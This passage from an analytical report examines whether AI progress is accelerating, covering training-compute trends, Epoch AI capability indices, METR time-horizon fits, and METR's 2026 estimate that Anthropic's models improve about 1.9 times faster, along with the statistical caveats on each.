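| Training time | 1.53 times (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

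Growth in total compute did not differ significantly between the top 5, top 10 and top 15, though the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth in the top 5. Better use of the chips may have raised compute by another factor of 1.1 a year, but data on this were available for only 22 models.

The split suggests that a slowdown could come from training time. Epoch AI estimates that chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a training run longer than about nine months is worse than a shorter one started later. If training time keeps growing 1.4 times a year, it will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers did not compensate with more chips, growth in training compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, it could fall further,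 to 2.4 times a year, the rate at which computing power in frontier runs has been growing.

Even this predicted change would take years to detect. With four models a year, seven years of earlier data and noise of 0.4 OOM, a test would need about three years to detect the larger drop with 80% power, and about seven years to detect the smaller one.

### What is missing since 2025

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have found an acceleration or a slowdown in training compute. Epoch AI estimates its current growth rates by fitting single exponentials. Better methods would not help much, because the developers of the leading closed models no longer disclose their compute, so the most informative data points are missing or inferred.

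Epoch AI's table contains 22 notable models from 2025, up to September, but not GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. Only three of the 22 exceed 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. xAI made two of these, so if outsiders are wrong about its hardware, the compute estimates for most of the recent frontier would shift.

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, from July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute should have grown nearly sevenfold by then. A real stall and a lack of disclosure would look the same in the data. The trend itself probably includes little data from 2026. On its dashboard, Epoch AI puts the increase in training compute among the top five language models since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which fivefold annual growth would produce in less than six years.

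The known records show no sign of a change in slope. Compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. But if the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the later rate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.3 a year.

### Chips, data centres and spending as alternatives

Hardware is harder to hide than a training run. Several series measure it, or the money spent on it.

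| Series | Growth per year | Slope (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 0.52 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers (2025 estimate) | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers (2025 estimate) | 1.9 times | 0.28 |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times | 0.54 |

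The growth rates follow from doubling times in Epoch AI's data, which are seven months for data centres and nine and 13 months for supercomputers.

Chip sales are the best candidate for a test because they give a value every quarter and nobody has to decide which models are notable. They are also the only compute series with a recent test, in which Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024. The evidence was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against a slowdown. Even if the noise were as low as 0.05 orders of magnitude, eleven quarters of data could reliably reveal a break at the midpoint only if it were as large as a fall in growth from about 3.3 to 1.9 times a year.

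Chip totals have their own errors. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) points out that they are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Sales also come in bursts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because of a switch to a more powerful chip.

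Tracking spending avoids the need to estimate chip speeds, but the amount of compute a dollar buys has not grown steadily. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The compute trend would therefore have bent upward even if spending had grown at a steady rate. Spending may also reach a limit, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital expenditure of five large technology companies is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

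None of these series is a direct substitute for training compute, because developers can change the share of chips they devote to one run. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in frontier runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, close to the 2.3 for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Training compute grew faster than the chip stock mainly because runs became longer. A run's computing power can also grow faster than the stock if the run takes a larger share of chips, but only temporarily.

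### When training is more than one run

In 2018, OpenAI chose to measure compute per training run because it thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Sevilla and colleagues also counted only the final run. Final training runs now "account for a minority of R&D compute spending", according to the title of a March 2026 article in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A change in the share of a company's research compute that goes into final training runs can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one. Suppose research compute grows steadily by 5 times a year, while that share falls from 30% to 10% over two years. The compute of final runs then grows by only 2.9 times a year, and a test on released models could show a slowdown even though the company's research compute kept growing at the same rate.

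Estimates of training compute depend on how reinforcement learning is counted. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, at 4.0 × 10²⁴. An analyst could count R1 at its full total, count only the 0.6 × 10²⁴ that came after V3, or leave R1 out as a modified version of an existing model. Epoch AI leaves such models out of its split into chips, time and speed because they are less informative about pre-training, the initial run on a large body of data. That rule would hide even explosive growth in reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to the totals only from some date onwards would create a jump at that date. An analyst can avoid both problems by recording pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, then testing each series and their sum.

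Inference, which means running trained models, needs yet another measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. A test on raw operations would miss most of that difference.

The most complete alternative is the total compute each company uses for all purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of this total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, first released in September 2026 with 90% intervals. An analyst needs these totals to check whether compute explains faster progress at one developer, as METR did when it found that compute growth did not account for Anthropic's acceleration. But there is only one estimate per company at the end of each year, so it will be a long time before anyone can test the totals for a change of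 slope.

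## Capability indices and time horizons: what the tests have shown

Tests of AI capability have mostly found an acceleration in 2024, whereas no recent test has found one in training compute. Capability is easier to track, because outsiders can run benchmarks on any released model even if its developer doesn't disclose the compute used to train it. The rate of progress since 2024 is now fairly well known, but the rate before 2024 is much less certain, and the size of the acceleration depends on both.

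### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding those near either end, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The intervals for the ECI come from a bootstrap that repeats this search in every sample. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

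| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Adding a break lowered AIC by 5.2 and BIC by 3.4. Epoch AI converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. AICc, which is more suitable for 17 data points, favours the break by only 1.6, a ratio of about 2.2. The model with a break also had the lower BIC in about 80% of bootstrap samples, but this doesn't mean the break is 80% likely to be real, because the samples are all drawn from data that already contain the bend.

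The improvement in fit corresponds to an F of about 10. With so few points, a test that searches for the break date requires an F of about 9 for significance at the 5% level, so the break is narrowly significant if the noise is independent. But the residuals from the two lines have a lag-one correlation of about 0.2. By the rough rule for autocorrelation, that would reduce F to between 6 and 7, below the threshold. Taken alone, this fit is suggestive evidence of an acceleration.

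Ho and colleagues found nearly the same acceleration with an earlier version of the index. Their slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, with a break in April 2024. The two results use the same method and much of the same benchmark data, so they provide little independent support for each other.

### How much depends on the earliest scores

Epoch AI warns that several early scores, especially those from before 2023, have very wide intervals. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2, which is as wide as two years of progress at the older rate. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, has an interval only 3.2 points wide. The first five records account for 78% of the squared residuals, so the fit also violates the assumption of equal scatter.

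Refitting the joined lines to Epoch AI's published scores, with the break fixed at April 2024, shows how the early models affect the result.

| First model included | Number of records | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The later slope barely changes, but the earlier one falls by two-thirds. Epoch AI says that its conclusions do not change substantially without the models from before 2023, which is true of the direction of the change in slope but not of its size.

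Errors in the early scores could also exaggerate the acceleration. If the true scores of the three earliest models were each 18 points lower, the two slopes would be equal. The lower limits of their intervals are 16 to 22 points below the estimates, so each true score would have to be near its lower limit. This is unlikely, but less unlikely than if the errors were independent, because Epoch AI estimated the three scores from largely the same few old benchmarks.

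### Comparing eight curves by their forecasts

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It did not need a penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits the noise in old data will usually forecast badly.

The study used four measures. Two are indices built for it, using a statistical model that lets questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones.

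| Measure | First forecast uses data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, with GPT-3.5 added | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | Steady growth |

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways:

- Only models that beat all earlier ones.
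- Only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The best score so far on each day, held constant between records.
- The best score so far on each day, with a straight line drawn between records.

The last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions. The daily versions contain hundreds of values but no more information than the few releases behind them, so this agreement shows only that those conclusions do not depend on how the series is prepared.

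The eight candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, joined lines, and five smooth curves that bend upward. Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to the first cut-off, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

Successive forecasts share most of their data and are often about the same models. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026, so the ranking depends on far fewer independent trials than the number of forecasts suggests. The separate lines also have an advantage because their forecasts use each future model's type, which the analyst supplies. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models were coming.

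Epoch AI checked which curves were close to the best by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these cases, so with fewer than 20 releases, a single case is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test. A curve outside the best group has not been rejected at the 5% level, because removing one point shows how much the ranking depends on that point, but a new set of AI models could change the ranking much more.

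The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions, which would explain why progress there did not speed up. The other explanation is a lack of early data, which would make the result uninformative, and it isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is correct.

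### A change in the mix of models

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the three measures that accelerated, so neither type's rate of improvement increased over time. The frontier trend bends upward because reasoning models, which improve faster, took over from the others. Unlike the revenue total in Todd's example, the frontier moved onto a new, steeper trend, so its progress did become faster.

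If a new type of model caused the change, the frontier should now follow the new line until something else changes, whereas an exponential or a hyperbola fitted to the same data would predict further acceleration every year.

A jump in scores when reasoning models arrived would also explain the date of the break. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the older line in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A fit that requires the two lines to meet will therefore place the break too early if scores really jumped in September 2024. So a breakpoint in April 2024 is not evidence that the cause came before reasoning models.

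It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that they improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The second figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next record. Excluding GPT-4, the nine remaining records in that group give a slope of 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the two slopes falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Either GPT-4 was unusually capable for its time, or non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster by early 2024.

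Reasoning and non-reasoning models also come from almost entirely separate periods. Epoch AI classifies all but seven models up to February 2025 as non-reasoning and every later model as reasoning, and the two groups overlap for less than six months. Epoch AI notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at around the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes at once.

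### Whether reasoning models are speeding up

Epoch AI describes the trend for reasoning models as linear. An ordinary regression on the trend's 13 records, from September 2024 to June 2026, gives a slope with a 95% interval of 12.8 to 15.6 points a year, the best-measured rate in the series.

The evidence that the trend is a straight line is weaker. Adding a quadratic term to these 13 scores gives an acceleration of 2.6 points per year per year, with a p-value of about 0.3 and a 95% interval from −2.9 to 8.1. At the upper limit, the slope would have risen from about 7 to 21 points a year in 21 months. At the lower limit, it would have ended the period 5 points a year lower than it started. The data give no reason to prefer a curve, but they cannot rule out a large acceleration within this period.

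### METR's doubling times depend on the start date

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In January 2026, METR revised its estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The table gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks, with intervals where METR published them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Slope, new tasks (OOM a year) |
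|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 0.56 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 0.84 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.24 |

If growth had been steady, the slope would be the same for every start date, apart from noise. The slope since 2024 is 2.2 times the slope since 2019 on the new tasks, and 1.8 times on the old ones. These ratios understate the difference between early and late growth, because the period since 2019 includes the period since 2024. But METR gives no uncertainty interval for the period since 2024, and choosing a start date after seeing the curve raises the same problem as choosing a break date that way.

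The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 188 days. On the new tasks, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the trend since 2019 combines old and new estimates, and METR found it slightly less linear than the original trend.

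Allowing for errors in the human task times has changed the estimated doubling time only slightly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including their failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error, which could arise if more capable people attempted the harder tasks.

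### The ceiling of the task suite

To estimate a horizon, METR relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The tasks must include some that the model often fails, because otherwise the data do not show where its success rate drops to 50%.

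METR's suite is running out of such tasks. It contains 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 before the revision. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Judged on these tasks alone, a model that solved 25 of them would have a horizon of 33 hours, one that solved 28 would have a horizon of 75 hours, and one that solved all 31 would have no finite estimate. Solving 28 tasks rather than 25 would therefore raise the estimated horizon by as much as three and a half months of progress at the latest rate.

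With the additional tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval still runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, they will inflate the newest models' horizons but barely affect the older models', which would create a false acceleration. If a model solves almost every task and the analyst plots a cautious lower limit instead of an estimate, the series will bend down. Both errors affect the newest models' horizons, and tests for acceleration are sensitive to those points.

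The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the earlier plot had shown a doubling every four months. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

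Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but it also changes the suite just when analysts want to know whether growth has changed. As with the January revision, the safest comparison would use models that METR tested on both versions of the suite.

### The S-curve as a rival explanation

Epoch AI compared eight curves, none of which levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, which does level off, to METR's time horizons, in minutes, for 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so if this fit is right, growth would already have begun to slow.

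In Ge and colleagues' comparison, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340. This measure greatly favours the S-curve. A 20% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes adds about 760 to the sum of squares, while a 20% miss on GPT-4's adds about 1. The S-curve was fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon, where both misses count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

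An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. The best horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data used to fit the curve, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval for that estimate extends down to 110 minutes, so this result alone does not refute the curve. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest ECI score rose by 12.5 points. If 5 points still correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would have grown from about two hours to about 13. Given both results, a ceiling near 200 minutes now looks very unlikely.

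Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies the ability of the base model by a factor for reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Overall progress then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. They also prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time, with growth slowing as each component matures.

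This mechanism explains continued growth better than it explains acceleration. A product of S-curves in raw units, like a single one, can never accelerate on a log scale. In the model fitted to METR's data, an upward bend can come only from the reasoning factor, which is zero for older models and then switches on. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that reasoning models changed the trend.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until July 2026, so data from before then are almost useless for choosing between them, however well either curve fits. METR's November update is some evidence against an early plateau, but it covers only a few months in which the forecasts differ.

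### An index has no natural scale

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, which any claim of accelerating capability needs. On an interval scale, each extra unit represents the same increase, as with degrees Celsius. A small gain on a benchmark may be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse, so scores can show which model is better but not by how much.

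Changing the zero or the unit of an index leaves the slope ratio the same, but rescaling the index unevenly can change the result. In Epoch AI's fit, the two lines meet at a score of 129.4. If each point above that score counted as 0.54 points, the later slope would fall to 8.3 and the bend would disappear, though every model would keep its rank. Conversely, stretching the upper part of a straight trend would create an acceleration.

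The assumed S-shaped relationship between capability and benchmark scores determines the spacing of the ECI. On a benchmark of standard steepness, one unit of capability in Ho and colleagues' model raises a score from 50% to 73%, the next raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. The index treats these three gains as equal. This is a reasonable convention, but someone who cares about the last few failures might value the third gain most, while someone who counts solved problems would value it least.

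One reply is that time horizons have a meaningful unit and accelerated too. Across models that appear in both data sets, Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But a task's difficulty for an AI does not necessarily rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and its relationship with the logarithm was close to linear elsewhere. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

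The best models crossed that easy stretch mainly in 2024, when the trend appeared to speed up, so the scale may account for part of the bend. It cannot explain the growth that followed, which was entirely above the flat region. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. On a scale of difficulty, the acceleration would probably look smaller in 2024 and larger in 2025.

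A better, more practical defence of these scales is that if a measure rose in a straight line for years and then left that line, its growth changed, whatever its units mean. Knowing this helps to forecast the measure, but it does not support the claim that intelligence itself is growing twice as fast.

Comparing release dates avoids the problem because it requires only the order of the scores. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model of February 2025, scored only one point more than o1-mini, a reasoning model released five and a half months earlier. No rescaling that preserves the order of the models can remove that lead in time. Such comparisons can show that one type of model was ahead, but not whether the slope changed.

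### Errors that several measures share

The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's horizons are far from independent, so their agreement strengthens the case for acceleration less than it seems to. Because they score many of the same models, an unusually good release raises all three. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three measures would contain about as much information as 1.15 independent ones.

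Epoch AI points out that all three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking also makes these subjects good targets for reinforcement learning. The acceleration may therefore be real for such tasks but smaller or absent elsewhere, and adding more automatically scored benchmarks would not reveal the difference.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this bias has made the charts misleading. According to data from inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that its AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam sees the same gap at Google. These data come closer to the work people care about, but four months is far too short to test for a change of slope, and METR's headline figure uses 50%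 reliability rather than 80%. Only the slower growth bears on acceleration, because the horizon could be lower on messy work and still grow at the same rate.

The same caution applies to AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That acceleration came after the one in 2024, so it would be a second change rather than further confirmation of the first.

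## Measuring acceleration inside one AI company

Acceleration at a single developer matters in practice because companies' safety policies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and for AI research and development (R&D) the trigger can be the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Anthropic judges its own pace against a factor of 2. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that how fast progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

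### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

A company can pass such a threshold long before AI does its research unaided. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

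In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any slope ratio from such a short series.

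In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

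Outsiders can rarely check such judgements, because companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on internal tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum that third parties could audit. For AI R&D it has three steps:

1. Quantify AI progress.
2. Determine a baseline trend in its rate.
3. Determine whether a new model breaks that trend.

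The baseline has to stay fixed. If the rate of progress doubles and stays at the new level, and the analyst compares each year with the average of the two years before it, the slope ratio is 2 in the first year, 1.33 in the second and 1 in the third. By the third year the ratio no longer shows the acceleration, although progress is still twice as fast as it was before the change.

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the observed rate of progress, whatever its cause. A company whose progress doubled because it hired more researchers would also cross it. Anthropic's statement in August was about how much AI had sped up its research. That is harder to measure because it requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without AI.

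### Anthropic's estimates before November

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, which was within the error of the trend.

Mythos Preview therefore looks like a break in the trend, while Opus 4.7 does not. Anthropic's slope ratio leaves out Opus 4.7 because it uses only models that advance the frontier, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Leaving out later, lower scores is the usual drawback of a record series. Even so, Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that Anthropic's research had not sped up, because any help that researchers got from Mythos Preview would take months to appear in a finished model.

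One high score is not enough to determine a slope unless we know when the break occurred. The table shows the ratio that Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap would imply if it had built up steadily over different periods.

| Time since the break | Slope after the break (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |

The gap could also be a one-off jump. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) We can tell whether growth has returned to its old rate only from models released after a jump.

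Later estimates used more models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's test results, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's assessment in November gave 1.9. This sequence does not mean that progress sped up during those weeks, partly because the 1.5 was a minimum. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that METR attributed the step from 1.7 to 1.9 to its inclusion of data from new models that Anthropic had not released.

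A slope ratio also detects acceleration late. In its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's R&D, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. Scores of finished models can show only the past effect. To judge the future effect, METR needed other evidence, including ten working days of tests on five tasks.

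### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published the result on 5 November.

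METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, which excludes 1, so the change in slope is statistically significant under METR's preferred analysis.

The interval is lopsided, as intervals for ratios usually are, and too wide to settle whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of 2. If other estimates had intervals of the same relative width, an estimate would have to be above about 2.5 for its lower limit to exceed 2, and below about 1.4 for its upper limit to be under 2. For estimates between those values, a threshold policy needs to specify the burden of proof. A company that must act unless it can show that its pace has less than doubled would have to act now, while one that must act only after the data show a doubling could wait.

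Whether the interval is wide enough also depends on how METR chose the break date, October 2025. That date is one year before METR finished its work, so it may be a default, in which case the interval needs no correction for searching the scores for a break. But METR's account of the causes includes factors specific to late 2025, so the date may instead have come from the scores. If it did, the interval is too narrow unless it allows for that search.

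### What only the wider range covers

When METR varied the analysis, the estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This variation adds to the uncertainty in the 95% interval, which covers only the scatter of the scores under one set of analysis choices. If the lowest and highest estimates had intervals of the same relative width as the main one, those intervals would run from about 0.9 to 1.6 and from about 2.3 to 4.3. At least one analysis would then not show a significant acceleration.

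Including models from all developers reduces the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If Anthropic's scores shortly before the break were too low, the baseline is too flat and 1.9 is an overestimate. If other developers tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, the comparison is flawed, and Anthropic's own series may be the better guide.

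The baseline may also be too low because, as METR noted, growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate were 36% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 without any change in the recent scores. If growth really was slow in those years, adding more models from the same period to the sample would not correct the baseline.

Unreleased models add data where the series has the least. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. A fourth unreleased model dates from 2022. According to thezvi, the recent models refute the idea of a single jump at Mythos, because scores kept rising faster than the old trend afterwards. This is the right kind of evidence for a change of slope, but outsiders cannot check it.

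Adding unreleased models to a trend can create false acceleration if they are dated differently from the released ones. Suppose Anthropic releases each model three months after training ends, and progress is perfectly steady. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest appear three months too early relative to the rest. Fifteen months of progress then seem to have taken twelve, which gives a false slope ratio of 1.25.

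METR's overall judgement takes into account more than the AECI statistics. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view. Thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

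### Well-specified tasks and real research

Benchmarks may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. METR listed this as a reason its estimate could be too high, because the AECI consists of tasks with easily checked answers and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. METR's time-horizon suite is also close to saturation.

If Naam is right that benchmark trends increasingly overstate progress on real research, the slope ratio is lower for real work than for the AECI. For example, if real capability kept pace with the AECI until October 2025 and then grew only 70% as fast, a ratio of 1.9 on the index would be about 1.3 for real work.

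Naam's argument uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so it gives no direct evidence about the size of the margin at Anthropic. METR in effect replies by limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks and calling the link with broader capability uncertain. That limit is fair, but it leaves open whether Anthropic has accelerated in the way its safety policy is meant to detect.

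### Redactions and independence

Readers cannot reproduce METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

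Thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. The redacted evidence may well support this, since METR saw it before reaching its conclusion. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. Because the evidence is redacted, how much to trust METR's judgement depends on its record. The redactions do not narrow the published interval.

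McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and its position under its safety policy. The report could help a good deal if it gave the scores and dates behind the AECI trend, because other analysts could then try different breaks and model sets.

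METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Whether the faster pace will last

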